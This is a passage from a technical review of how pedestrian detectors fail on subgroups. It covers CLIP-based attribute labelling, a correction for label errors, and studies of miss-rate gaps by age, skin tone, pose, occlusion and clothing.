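4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the crop's embedding and each sentence's embedding. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
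5. Turn the similarities into probabilities and keep the most likely value.

The last step uses the softmax function. If *sₖ* is the similarity between the crop and sentence *k*, then

P(k) = exp(100 · sₖ) / Σ exp(100 · sⱼ), summed over all the sentences *j*

The factor of 100, which CLIP learned in training, turns small differences in similarity into confident labels. Similarities of 0.25 for "young" and 0.23 for "old" give "young" a probability of 88%.

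This probability only measures how well one sentence matches the crop relative to the other, so it can be high even if neither describes the crop well. Human annotators can answer "impossible to tell", but CLIP, given two sentences about clothing colour, assigns a colour even to a black silhouette.

The labels also depend on the wording of the prompts. In 2023, Gannamaneni and colleagues wrote several sentences for each value, using words such as "man", "lady" and "guy", and averaged the resulting probabilities. On celebrity portraits, this raised accuracy from 78 to 86% for age and from 53 to 90% for goatees. For pale skin, however, accuracy fell from 84 to 56%, possibly because the new sentences included words such as "sickly", which widened the meaning of "pale".

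Annotating with CLIP takes little compute because it encodes each crop only once. Adding an attribute then requires encoding only a few more sentences, which can be used for every crop in the dataset.

### From celebrity portraits to pedestrians

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested these labels on CelebA (the celebrity portraits from the comparison with DOMINO and Spotlight) and on pedestrians from three other sources. For 19,090 simulated pedestrians from CARLA, they compared the labels with the simulator's own. For Cityscapes and the railway dataset RailSem19, two people checked the labels of about 60 crops each. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

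| Attribute | CelebA | CARLA | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99 | 71 | 92 | 89 |
| Age (two groups) | 86 | 59 | 65 | 68 |
| Skin colour | 56 | 73 | – | – |
| Shirt colour | – | 45 | 78 | 66 |
| Trouser colour | – | 17 | 48 | 50 |

Even on portraits, high accuracy on a rare attribute can hide many false positives. CLIP was 93% accurate on baldness, but only 19% of the people it labelled bald were bald, so a "bald" slice built from these labels would consist mostly of people with hair.

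On Cityscapes, CLIP recognised gender well but labelled 21 of the 48 young people "old". Its age accuracy was 65%, while always answering "young" would have scored 80%. These were also easy cases, because each crop showed a single person in a box of at least 25,000 pixels, which corresponds to someone about 250 pixels tall and 17 metres from the camera.

Street crops are difficult for CLIP to annotate because they usually show the whole body, which makes the face small, and the person may be partly hidden, in an unusual pose or badly lit. CLIP also has trouble with trousers because it seems to respond to the dominant colour in the crop, whichever garment it belongs to. Its predictions for shirts and trousers had a correlation of 0.71 on Cityscapes and 0.90 on CARLA.

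CARLA's rendered pedestrians also look different from the photographs CLIP learned from, which may explain part of CLIP's low scores on CARLA. The scoring was stricter too, because each garment in CARLA has one fixed colour, whereas the two people checking real crops only judged whether CLIP's answer was plausible. The colour results for real pedestrians may therefore somewhat overstate CLIP's accuracy.

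### Checking 60 crops per label

In 2025, Gannamaneni and colleagues built CLIP into a complete procedure for finding weak slices, the Systematic Weakness Detector. It takes a dataset, a list of attributes and the detector's result for each pedestrian. It removes small pedestrians, pads the remaining crops to squares and labels them with a larger version of CLIP, then passes the resulting table to the ranking algorithm SliceLine. CLIP doesn't have to label size, which comes from the existing boxes, or, in BDD100k, occlusion, which the dataset already annotates.

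Based on the reported slice sizes, the size filter left only about 2,240 pedestrians from the 10,000 BDD100k images, fewer than one for every four images. It left about 7,470 in Cityscapes and 2,120 in RailSem19.

The researchers measured label quality by checking 60 random crops for each attribute value by hand. Precision is the share of labels that are correct, and recall is the share of people with an attribute whom CLIP labels correctly. The table gives precision followed by recall, in per cent.

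| CLIP's label | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95 / 76 | 99 / 70 | 97 / 55 |
| Young | 69 / 93 | 56 / 97 | 42 / 94 |
| Female | 84 / 90 | 97 / 95 | 85 / 87 |
| Male | 94 / 88 | 97 / 97 | 94 / 92 |
| Bright clothing | 81 / 30 | 85 / 23 | 79 / 66 |
| Dark clothing | 76 / 96 | 65 / 97 | 82 / 89 |
| Dark skin | 82 / 92 | 55 / 71 | 56 / 76 |
| White skin | 99 / 96 | 95 / 91 | 89 / 75 |
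| Blurry | 71 / 42 | 63 / 87 | 87 / 64 |
| Not blurry | 48 / 74 | 95 / 82 | 84 / 95 |
| Construction worker | – | – | 65 / 55 |
| Not a construction worker | – | – | 97 / 98 |

Recall can be low even when precision is high, as the figures for bright clothing on Cityscapes show. They imply that CLIP labelled about 110 of every 1,000 pedestrians "bright" and was right about 85% of them, or 94. But 35% of the 890 people labelled "dark" also wore bright clothes, which adds about 311. CLIP therefore found 94 of 405 brightly dressed people, a recall of 23%. Counting the labels would give about one brightly dressed pedestrian in nine, when the true figure was about two in five.

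Checking 60 crops for each of ten attribute values takes 50 minutes at five seconds per crop, compared with an estimated 1,000 hours to label 30,000 pedestrians fully by hand. The results are rough, since a precision of 55% measured on 60 crops has a 95% range of about 43 to 67%.

### Correcting an error rate for wrong labels

Wrong labels mix people from different groups, which usually makes the groups look more alike. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the labels are wrong.

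Let *a* be the detector's true error rate for people in a group and *b* its true error rate for everyone else. CLIP answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether someone belongs to the group. A share *p* of the "yes" labels and a share *q* of the "no" labels are correct. The remaining 1 − *p* of the people labelled "yes" are really outsiders, so the observed error rates are

o(yes) = p · a + (1 − p) · b

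o(no) = (1 − q) · a + q · b

These equations rest on an independence assumption. Within the group, the detector must fail equally often on people with right and wrong labels, and the same must hold outside it. Multiplying the first equation by *q* and the second by 1 − *p*, then subtracting, removes *b*:

q · o(yes) − (1 − p) · o(no) = (p + q − 1) · a

The true error rate in the group is therefore

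a = [q · o(yes) − (1 − p) · o(no)] / (p + q − 1)

Suppose 70% of the "yes" labels and 90% of the "no" labels are correct, and the observed error rates are 20% and 10%. Then

a = (0.9 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.10) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25

The same method gives *b* = 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8.3%. The detector is three times as likely to fail on the group as on other people, although it first appeared to be only twice as likely.

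Subtracting one of the original equations from the other also shows that the observed gap is (*p* + *q* − 1) times the true gap, which here is 0.6 × 16.7 = 10 percentage points. If *p* + *q* = 1, people labelled "yes" are no more likely to belong to the group than those labelled "no", so the labels contain no information about the group and the formula would divide by zero. When *p* + *q* is close to 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and small sampling errors become large errors in the estimated gap.

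The Systematic Weakness Detector ranks slices once by observed error rate and once by corrected error rate, then merges the two rankings and discards slices whose denominator is close to zero. Checking 60 crops for every combination of attributes would take too long, so the program combines the precisions of the individual labels. This assumes that errors in different labels are unrelated, although a badly lit crop could easily cause mistakes in both the clothing and skin colour labels.

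### Tests with known answers

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the correction on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine attributes, where they knew the true labels and could add as many errors as they liked. With good labels, the method found the same weak slices as a search with perfect labels. With medium or bad labels, a ranking based on observed error rates missed many of the roughly 30 weak slices. The merged list recovered most of them but also included some false ones. The test favoured the method because the researchers did not make the label errors depend on the detector's errors.

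CelebA was a harder test, since its images, CLIP's labels and the errors of the tested model were all real. These are three of the groups on which that model did badly:

| Slice | Observed error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in hats | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Young people in hats | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| People in hats without a beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

The correction brought the estimates for women and young people much closer to the truth. It did not help for people without a beard, where the observed rate was 18 percentage points too low and the corrected rate was 18 points too high. The uncorrected ranking put pale-skinned people in hats first, but the denominator check removed this slice because CLIP's labels for pale skin were too unreliable. Among the top 60 slices, the merged ranking found all the true weaknesses and some false ones.

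Gannamaneni and colleagues consider it safer to overestimate a detector's errors than to underestimate them. That makes sense for a list of suspected weaknesses that someone will check, but less so for a published error rate or for deciding where to spend money on new training images.

### Weak slices in three street datasets

The correction casts doubt on the BDD100k ranking, in which all five top slices contained "not blurry". Only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" ones were correct, so the denominator is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, and the formula multiplies any observed gap between sharp and blurry crops by more than five. If four more of the 60 "not blurry" crops had been labeled correctly, the factor would have been about four. If four fewer had been, it would have been almost eight. The slices still passed the check for small denominators.

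The researchers tested different models on the other two datasets, and different attributes dominated. For Cityscapes, they used SETR, a network that assigns a category to every pixel. For RailSem19, they used a Panoptic-FCN model that an industrial partner had trained on its own data. This model also separates individual people.

| Dataset | Slice | Pedestrians | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
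| Cityscapes (average 1.5%) | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| | Dark skin, dark clothing | 591 | 9.2% |
| | Female, dark skin | 349 | 9.0% |
| | Dark skin, not blurry | 766 | 7.8% |
| | Dark skin | 997 | 5.9% |
| RailSem19 (average 64%) | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |
| | Young, not blurry | 349 | 91% |
| | Dark skin, dark clothing | 405 | 88% |
| | Young, not a construction worker | 510 | 87% |
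| | Young | 541 | 87% |

Dark skin appears in all five Cityscapes slices, but only 55% of the people given this label had dark skin. Gannamaneni and colleagues left skin colour out of their 2023 Cityscapes test because it varied so little in their sample. The 2025 paper notes that many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey. CLIP may be more likely to label people in shadow as dark-skinned, and the detector may be more likely to miss them, in which case part of the apparent weakness would come from the light. The test set also included the Cityscapes training images, which SETR had probably been trained on. This may explain its low average error rate.

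The 100% figure on RailSem19 is an artefact. The reported gap of 46 percentage points above the average implies a corrected error rate of about 110%, which is impossible. The labels are a likely reason, as only 42% of people labelled "young" were young and only 56% of those labelled "dark skin" had dark skin. The correction divides by 0.39 and 0.45 for the two attributes, and by their product, about 0.18, for the combination. The detector may still do badly on young people with dark skin, but the data don't show how badly.

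### When a dark crop defeats both models

The correction can also fail when its denominator is far from zero, if the crops that CLIP mislabels are the ones on which the detector fails. In this invented example, clothing colour has no effect on the detector, but the detector misses many pedestrians in dark, blurred crops, and CLIP labels everyone in those crops as wearing dark clothes.

| Clothing | Crop | Pedestrians | Missed | CLIP's label |
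|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Clear | 800 | 40 | Bright |
| Bright | Dark and blurred | 200 | 80 | Dark |
| Dark | Clear | 800 | 40 | Dark |
| Dark | Dark and blurred | 200 | 80 | Dark |

The detector's true miss rate is 12% for both clothing colours. By CLIP's labels, it misses 200 of 1,200 people in dark clothes (16.7%) and 40 of 800 in bright clothes (5%). Of the "dark" labels, 1,000 of 1,200 are correct, and all the "bright" ones are, so the formula's denominator is 0.83. The formula then gives miss rates of 19% for dark clothes and 5% for bright ones, which widens the apparent gap even though the true rates are equal.

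The low recall for bright clothing on BDD100k and Cityscapes makes this a realistic concern. Gannamaneni and colleagues found signs in their experiments that the independence assumption does not always hold. They also derive an exact formula, which adds terms for the difference in error rates between correctly and wrongly labelled people. They leave these terms out of the automatic procedure because estimating them, especially for combinations, would take too much human work.

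For a single attribute, the researchers could correct the miss rate with a modest amount of extra checking. For each label, they could check one sample from the detector's hits and another from its misses, instead of a single sample. In the example, 60% of the misses labelled "dark" and 88% of the hits labelled "dark" really show dark clothes. That makes 120 misses and 880 hits, so the correct miss rate is 12%. This method doubles the number of crops to check, and the checkers must still be able to see the clothing.

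### Later models that label images

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) also automates the choice of attributes. ChatGPT suggests attributes for a task, and BLIP, another model trained on images and text, proposes values for them and assigns these to every image. The tests covered lipstick, retail products and general object photographs, but not street pedestrians. Labelling time grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

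The successor, *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), first appeared under the name DebugAgent. It replaces BLIP with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V labels all the attributes of an image in one query, including properties of the background and the whole image, such as clutter and sharpness. It can also answer "not visible", which avoids some of the forced guesses in the two-sentence method.

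A query takes about six seconds. With 50 queries running at once, the whole procedure takes around 30 minutes for 10,000 images. At that rate, 30,000 pedestrian crops would take an hour and a half. This is much faster than human labelling, but each crop needs a separate query to a large model. Gannamaneni and colleagues chose CLIP partly because it needs less computing power.

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2 on cars and pedestrians in 2,481 KITTI images. Using three attributes per slice, they found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak slices for each of four detectors. They counted a slice as weak if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the overall average. Many of these slices overlap, and a slice could contain as few as ten examples, so the totals are a poor guide to how many separate problems the detectors had. The labels were still useful for choosing new training data. Retraining one detector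 with 500 images from the weakest slices raised its mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with 0.655 when the 500 images were chosen at random.

They argue that a few wrong labels hardly change a slice's average, and report minimal problems with GPT-4V's answers. The argument works for rare, random mistakes, but would not work for labels like CLIP's "dark clothing" on Cityscapes, 35% of which were wrong, or for mistakes concentrated in crops that are hard for the detector.

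Developers can also run a large model on their own computers. *Poutine* (2025) used Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 72 billion parameters, to write 240,500 descriptions of driving scenes in 24 hours on 12 A100 graphics processors. At that rate, about 835 descriptions per processor-hour, 30,000 descriptions would take about 36 processor-hours. Labelling a single small crop could take less processor time than describing a whole scene. In early tests, the model labelled important objects much better when it answered yes-or-no questions than when it described the objects freely.

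Another option is to adapt a model to the task. *Application of Vision-Language Model to Pedestrians Behavior and Scene Understanding* (2025) reports that unmodified CLIP performed poorly on street images that were blurred, poorly lit or partly obstructed. Its precision and recall improved after knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. *VLM-PAR* (2025) trains a small additional network to recognise pedestrian attributes, without changing the image and text encoders of SigLIP 2, a newer model similar to CLIP. It reports substantial gains on three standard collections of pedestrian crops, although its F1 score lagged behind in some cases.

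Attribute recognisers trained on labelled crops can be small and fast. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (El Mir, 2026) combines a detector with a compact network that recognises 61 attributes. The system processes 25 to 30 frames per second on a consumer graphics card. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but most attributes are absent from most people, so a model can score well by almost always predicting that an attribute is absent. The F1 score, averaged equally over all attributes, is only 36%.

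El Mir's system labels black upper-body clothing with 60% precision and 98% recall. CLIP labelled dark clothing on Cityscapes with 65% precision and 97% recall. Both models find nearly everyone in dark clothes but also apply the label to many other people. El Mir suggests that shadows and poor light make colours hard to tell apart. But his crops resemble surveillance images and his categories differ from CLIP's, so the figures don't show which model would label driving images better. A developer could compare them by running both on the same driving crops and checking 60 crops for each label.

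Better models should reduce errors on crops that a person can judge easily, such as the crops of young people that CLIP labelled "old", but they can do less when the crop lacks information. Gannamaneni and colleagues also distinguish errors caused by the labelling model from errors caused by low resolution, distance or occlusion, which affect human annotators too.

A crop also leaves out the surroundings. *GH-ESD* (2025), from researchers at Apple, argues that combinations of predefined attributes are not enough to explain object detectors' failures, which often depend on context, position and the relations between objects. Its method generates hypotheses about such patterns and tests them statistically. A vision-language model that is given the whole image could, for example, generate the hypothesis that a detector misses people standing beside a poster of a person, even if posters were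 not among the predefined attributes.

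## Pose, clothing, age and skin tone in real street images

A program can calculate some attributes from the positions of a person's joints, without a human or a model such as CLIP judging the crop. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, did this with a version of EuroCity Persons that marks 17 points on each body, from the ankles to the eyes, and records whether each point is hidden and which direction the person faces. They used only boxes taller than 60 pixels, which left 194,909 pedestrians.

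The researchers tested eight detectors. Five are designed for pedestrians and had been trained on CityPersons. The other three are versions of YOLOv12, a fast general-purpose detector. Two of these had no special training on pedestrians, and they trained the third further on CityPersons.

### Hidden joints

For each joint, Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared people who had it hidden with people who had it visible. Their measure is the equal opportunity difference (EOD), which is the miss rate of the smaller group minus the miss rate of the larger one. With almost 200,000 pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they also calculated Cohen's h, a measure of how far apart two proportions are:

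h = 2 · (arcsin √m₁ − arcsin √m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. A ten-point gap gives a larger h when both rates are low. Rates of 15% and 5% give an h of 0.34, while 60% and 50% give 0.20. Statisticians usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher on average for people with a hidden ankle, knee or hip than for people with the same joint visible. The gap was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and the nose. All eight detectors had the largest gaps for the lower body and the smallest for the head, but the size of the gaps varied a lot. The table shows the overall miss rate in per cent and two of the gaps in percentage points.

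| Detector | Overall miss rate | Left ankle hidden, compared with visible | Side view, compared with back view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6 | +6.4 | +2.5 |
| F2DNet | 11.4 | +11.7 | +4.8 |
| YOLOv12-X, general | 18.9 | +32.9 | +2.8 |
| YOLOv12-S, general | 19.8 | +32.7 | +3.7 |
| YOLOv12-S, trained on CityPersons | 22.9 | +20.9 | +7.9 |
| CSP | 25.1 | +16.8 | +10.1 |
| ALFNet | 34.1 | +28.7 | +9.8 |
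| MGAN | 41.9 | +31.8 | +9.2 |

Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that better detectors generally have smaller gaps. One exception is the larger general YOLO model, which misses fewer people than CSP but has almost twice its ankle gap. Overall miss rates are also hard to compare, because the same confidence threshold can allow many false alarms from one detector and few from another.

The figures don't isolate the effect of hiding a single joint. A parked car that hides someone's ankle usually hides the knee as well, so the ankle gap includes the effect of hiding other parts of the body.

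The small gap for the head seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, who found pedestrians with hidden heads particularly hard to detect. The definition of "hidden" may explain the difference. In the joint data, a joint counts as hidden even when the person's own body blocks it. The eyes are hidden in about half of all pedestrians, many of whom must be facing away, and people seen from behind were the easiest to detect. The gap could be much larger if the comparison included only heads hidden behind objects.

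### Legs, arms and viewing direction

The program labels a person's legs as apart if a knee is bent by more than 12 degrees, or if the legs spread from the hips at an angle of more than 10 degrees. This usually means the person is walking. Otherwise it labels the legs as together, which usually means the person is standing still. It labels an elbow as bent only if it is bent by at least 90 degrees, so the "straight" group includes many people with slightly bent arms.

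At the 0.25 threshold, these were the average gaps:

- Detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart.
- They missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow.
- They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind.

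The gaps for legs and arms were in the same direction for every detector at all four thresholds. At the strictest threshold, 0.75, the gap for legs ranged from 2.9 points for Cascade R-CNN to 15.7 for the larger general YOLO model. Side views were always harder than back views. The difference between side and front views was less consistent, and was close to zero for the two general YOLO models at low thresholds.

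These effects are much smaller than those of hidden joints. The average Cohen's h is 0.16 for legs, 0.12 for arms and 0.15 for side versus back views, compared with about 0.55 for a hidden ankle. Khoshkdahan and colleagues still consider them relevant to safety, because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road and a person standing still may be waiting to cross.

Rarity in the data doesn't explain the pattern. Straight arms are three times as common as bent ones, and the back view is the least common of the three directions. Size doesn't explain it either. When the researchers kept only people taller than 110 pixels, about half the total, every gap stayed in the same direction and the averages changed by at most 1.4 points.

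Occlusion could still contribute, because they report no similar check on people in full view. Someone waiting between two parked cars, for example, is both standing still and partly hidden. If the legs are hidden, the recorded leg position is also partly a guess.

Box shape may contribute to the gap for side views. Training the smaller YOLO model on CityPersons reduced its ankle gap but more than doubled the gap between side and back views, from 3.7 to 7.9 points. The fixed-width boxes in CityPersons are too wide for someone standing side-on with their legs together. If a detector has learned this shape, its box may reach an IoU of only about 0.6 with a tight box around the body, and a small further error would turn the detection into a miss. Box shape can't fully explain the gap, because Cascade R-CNN and F2DNet also trained on CityPersons and have small gaps.

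### Which body parts a detector relies on

Researchers can test which parts of the body a detector uses by changing the image of one person and seeing how the detector's output changes. Comparing different people can't show this directly. *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking* (Günder, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind. It is similar to KernelSHAP, an established technique that hides different combinations of features and estimates how much each feature contributes to the output.

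Suppose a detector gives a person a confidence of 0.9 when the head and legs are visible, 0.6 with only the legs, 0.3 with only the head and 0.1 with neither. The legs add 0.5 when the head is hidden and 0.6 when it is visible, an average of 0.55. The head adds 0.2 when the legs are hidden and 0.3 when they are visible, an average of 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.8, the difference in confidence between seeing both parts and seeing neither.

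Ten body parts give 1,024 combinations, and each requires another run of the detector, so KernelSHAP tests only a sample. Günder and colleagues report that their method gives more stable results when the sample is small, which makes it practical for large datasets. They demonstrated it on images from the CARLA simulator, so they have not yet confirmed that detectors depend on the legs in real streets.

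### Children and adults

The most detailed comparison by age in driving images comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, which they later published in revised form as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested four general detectors and four designed for pedestrians on CityPersons, the day and night images of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100k. With the usual IoU limit of 0.5, these are the average differences in miss rate, in percentage points:

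| Comparison | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Children minus adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Women minus men | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Darker minus lighter skin | 7.52 | 0.44 |

The result for children hardly changed between the first and final versions. In the final version, the eight detectors missed about 44% of children and about 24% of adults on average, and the gap ranged from roughly 13 to 30 percentage points across detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the best overall, missed 26% of children but only about 5% of adults. In the first version, children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

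Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random samples of 80, 60, 40 and 20% of the adults, and the gap stayed about the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing adults at random shouldn't change their miss rate much, and the 591 children were the same each time. The size of the gap is better evidence, since 20 points is far more than chance would normally produce with 591 children.

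An earlier study by Brandão, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found a gap in the same direction with mostly older methods. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the best 24, whose miss rates were on average 1.4 times as high for children. But the test set held only 589 people, about 40 of them children, and the pictures did not come from driving. All 24 methods were also tested on the same children, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be.

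Li and colleagues suspect that detectors have trouble with small figures rather than with children specifically. They found that children have smaller boxes than adults, and that undetected pedestrians have smaller boxes than detected ones. Both studies excluded very small figures, but among the remaining figures, children are still shorter on average. Brandão adds that children often run, play or bend down, and that they are rare in training images.

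The objection changes little for safety, because a child standing 20 metres from a car is harder to detect than an adult at the same distance, whatever the reason. The remedy, however, depends on the reason. A higher-resolution camera should help if the cause is size, while unusual proportions and movements call for more images of children. Comparing children and adults of the same pixel height would help to separate these causes, although the adults would be farther away.

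### Women and men

Both studies found small differences by sex. In Brandão's test, 24 of the 33 methods missed women more often than men, but the average difference was about one point and not statistically significant. The first version of Li and colleagues' study found an average difference of 1.1 points, which was also not significant.

That average covers both day and night. In the first version, the miss rates for women and men were almost equal by day, but at night all eight detectors missed women more often, by 3.5 points on average. The difference was significant for six of them. Clothing, hair or where people were walking could explain it, but the study did not separate these factors.

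### How the skin-tone gap shrank

The first version of the study by Li and colleagues had skin tone in its title and reported that detectors missed people with darker skin more often than those with lighter skin, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. Almost all of this gap came from two detectors. YOLOX missed 38.8% of people with darker skin but only 8.1% of those with lighter skin, and RetinaNet missed 38.8% and 10.8%. Across the other six detectors, the average gap was 0.2 points.

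These two results disappeared in the final version. When Li and colleagues sorted the images by contrast, neither detector missed more than about 5% of people with darker skin at any contrast level. The number of skin-tone labels was the same in both versions, and the miss rates for children changed for all four general detectors but for none of the four pedestrian-specific ones. The most likely explanation is therefore that the researchers changed how they ran or scored the general detectors. The 7.5-point gap comes from the earlier version, and Li and colleagues have since replaced it.

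The claim that detectors work less well for people with darker skin goes back to Wilson and colleagues, who published their study in 2019. They tested eight general-purpose models on 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin from the BDD100k validation images. Their measure was average precision, which combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds. The result depended heavily on how closely a predicted box had to match the true one:

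| Required IoU | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 points |
| 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 points |

At the usual limit of 0.5, there was almost no difference. The models found people in both groups about equally well but placed boxes less accurately around those with darker skin, which could matter when a car steers close past someone.

Wilson and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. When they removed partly hidden people, the gap at the stricter limit stayed almost the same, at 12.5 points. Low light did not explain it either, since one model they trained did better on darker skin at night, although those images included only 15 people with darker skin. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study for a 2.8-point loss of precision in low light, but the study reports a gap of that size for day and night images combined.

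How a dataset draws the box around a person may also matter. All eight models had trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where the box usually leaves out an umbrella or suitcase, while the boxes in BDD100k often include them. If people in one group carried more such items, the models' boxes for them would match the annotated boxes less well. However, a model trained on BDD100k still had a gap of 6.3 points at the stricter limit. Giving people with darker skin three times the weight in training improved the scores of both groups and reduced the gap to 5.1 points.

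The main weakness is the small sample. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points in either direction, which is more than the gap they found. To confirm a gap of five points, they would have needed about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. They reply that the gap persisted across models and training settings. This makes an accident of training unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that these particular 100 people were unusually hard to box, because most of the tests reused them.

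Later results do not confirm a general disadvantage for people with darker skin. Li and colleagues' final figure of 0.44 points is based on Wilson's labels for 3,513 people in the BDD100k training images. It agrees with Wilson's result at an IoU of 0.5, but it can't be used to test the finding about tighter boxes. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used the finer Monk scale and reported mixed results. When the researchers kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, the model did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The model was more likely to find people with lighter skin in well-lit images, but there was no significant difference in dim ones.

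Larger tests of skin tone will need different data, because only two of the six street datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined contain a substantial share of people with darker skin: BDD100k (12%) and nuImages (18%). The evidence so far does not show a large general difference in how often detectors miss pedestrians of different skin tones, but it does not rule out a difference.

### Clothing and carried objects

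Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2018), in *It's Not All About Size*, added 16 attributes to JAAD, a collection of driving videos from several countries. The attributes include dark clothing, long coats, hoods, bags, umbrellas and phones. They then compared seven detectors on pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

The two strongest detectors, MS-CNN and SDS-RCNN, both had trouble detecting children and people with less common attributes, such as umbrellas, hoods or backpacks. MS-CNN was best overall, but SDS-RCNN did better on umbrellas, backpacks, children and people seen from behind. A detector's overall rank was therefore a poor guide to its rank on a particular attribute.

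Some of these errors were badly placed boxes. SDS-RCNN, for example, sometimes drew a box around a bag or a body part instead of the whole person. Rasouli and colleagues suggest that detectors may partly learn to recognize common objects like bags instead of the person carrying them. They recommend more varied training images, including some taken in different weather, which also changes what people wear and carry.

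The study provides less evidence about clothing colour, because nearly 70% of the pedestrians wore dark clothes on both the upper and lower body, and Rasouli and colleagues found it very hard to separate attributes that often occur together. They also left out videos filmed at night or in heavy rain, when dark clothing might matter most. The dataset has 392,000 labelled boxes but far fewer people, because the same person appears in many video frames.

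There is still little evidence that dark clothing by itself makes detectors miss people in real street images. Gannamaneni and colleagues also found dark clothing among their weak slices, but they used labels from CLIP, which were often unreliable. Track tests of reflective clothing measure how the whole car responds, rather than the detector alone.

### Wheelchairs and unusual postures

There is even less evidence on wheelchair users. In the six datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled, people in wheelchairs and people on personal mobility devices such as scooters each made up less than 1% of the people on average. A typical test set therefore contains very few of them. If it had ten wheelchair users and a detector missed three, the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

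Specialised datasets contain more images of people with mobility aids. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), an earlier dataset called Mobility Aids has over 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but it shows only indoor settings such as hospitals. Another dataset has 5,819 images and also covers walking sticks and mobility scooters.

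*PMMA* (2026) presents a Polytechnique Montréal dataset of more than 28,000 images, with nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids, and tests seven detectors on it. Such datasets can be used to train detectors to recognise mobility aids. To find out whether an ordinary pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users, researchers would also need to compare its results for them with its results for people on foot at similar distances in the same kind of scene.

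The way people are labelled can also make it hard to tell how well detectors find those in unusual postures. CityPersons labels seated people and people in unusual postures separately from ordinary pedestrians, so a score for pedestrians alone doesn't measure how well a detector finds them. The leg labels used by Khoshkdahan and colleagues put someone kneeling to tie a shoe in the same group as someone walking, because both have a bent knee. Their minimum height of 60 pixels can also exclude a crouching person but include a standing one at the same distance. Their finding that detectors do better on people with bent knees therefore applies mainly to people walking, and not to someone who has fallen in the road.

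## Lighting, weather and crowding across detector architectures

Running two pedestrian detectors side by side helps a carmaker only if they miss different people. If every detector overlooks people in fog, the developers need other training images or another sensor. Bayzidi and colleagues, most of them at Volkswagen, compared six detectors on the same pedestrians as part of KI Absicherung. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis by co-author Smajić (2022), describes the experiments in much more detail.

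### Six detectors on synthetic streets

Smajić trained the detectors on 56,161 of the project's synthetic images, used 15,106 to choose the settings and tested on another 145,518. (The paper speaks of more than 200,000 training samples, which is probably the total of all three sets.)

Three of the detectors work in two stages. They first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. Faster R-CNN is the basic version. Mask R-CNN extends it to mark a person's pixels, and Keypoint R-CNN extends it to mark a person's joints. The other three detectors, FCOS, RetinaNet and SSD300, predict boxes in a single stage.

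Smajić scored only pedestrians that matter to a car driving at 50 km/h, which needs about 40 metres to stop under normal braking. He left out anyone more than 50 metres away. He also left out anyone behind another pedestrian if the overlap covered at least 60% of either person's box. An IoU of 0.25 was enough for a hit, because a detector has to guess the full extent of a half-hidden body. For each detector, he used the confidence threshold with the best F1 score on the validation images. These are the results on the synthetic test images:

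| Detector | Stages | Confidence threshold | Recall | Precision | LAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 2 | 0.80 | 89.4% | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2 | 0.80 | 88.8% | 97.7% | 50.9% |
| Keypoint R-CNN | 2 | 0.85 | 88.8% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| FCOS | 1 | 0.50 | 87.4% | 97.3% | 32.0% |
| RetinaNet | 1 | 0.40 | 85.4% | 93.6% | 39.9% |
| SSD300 | 1 | 0.25 | 68.1% | 80.6% | 85.6% |

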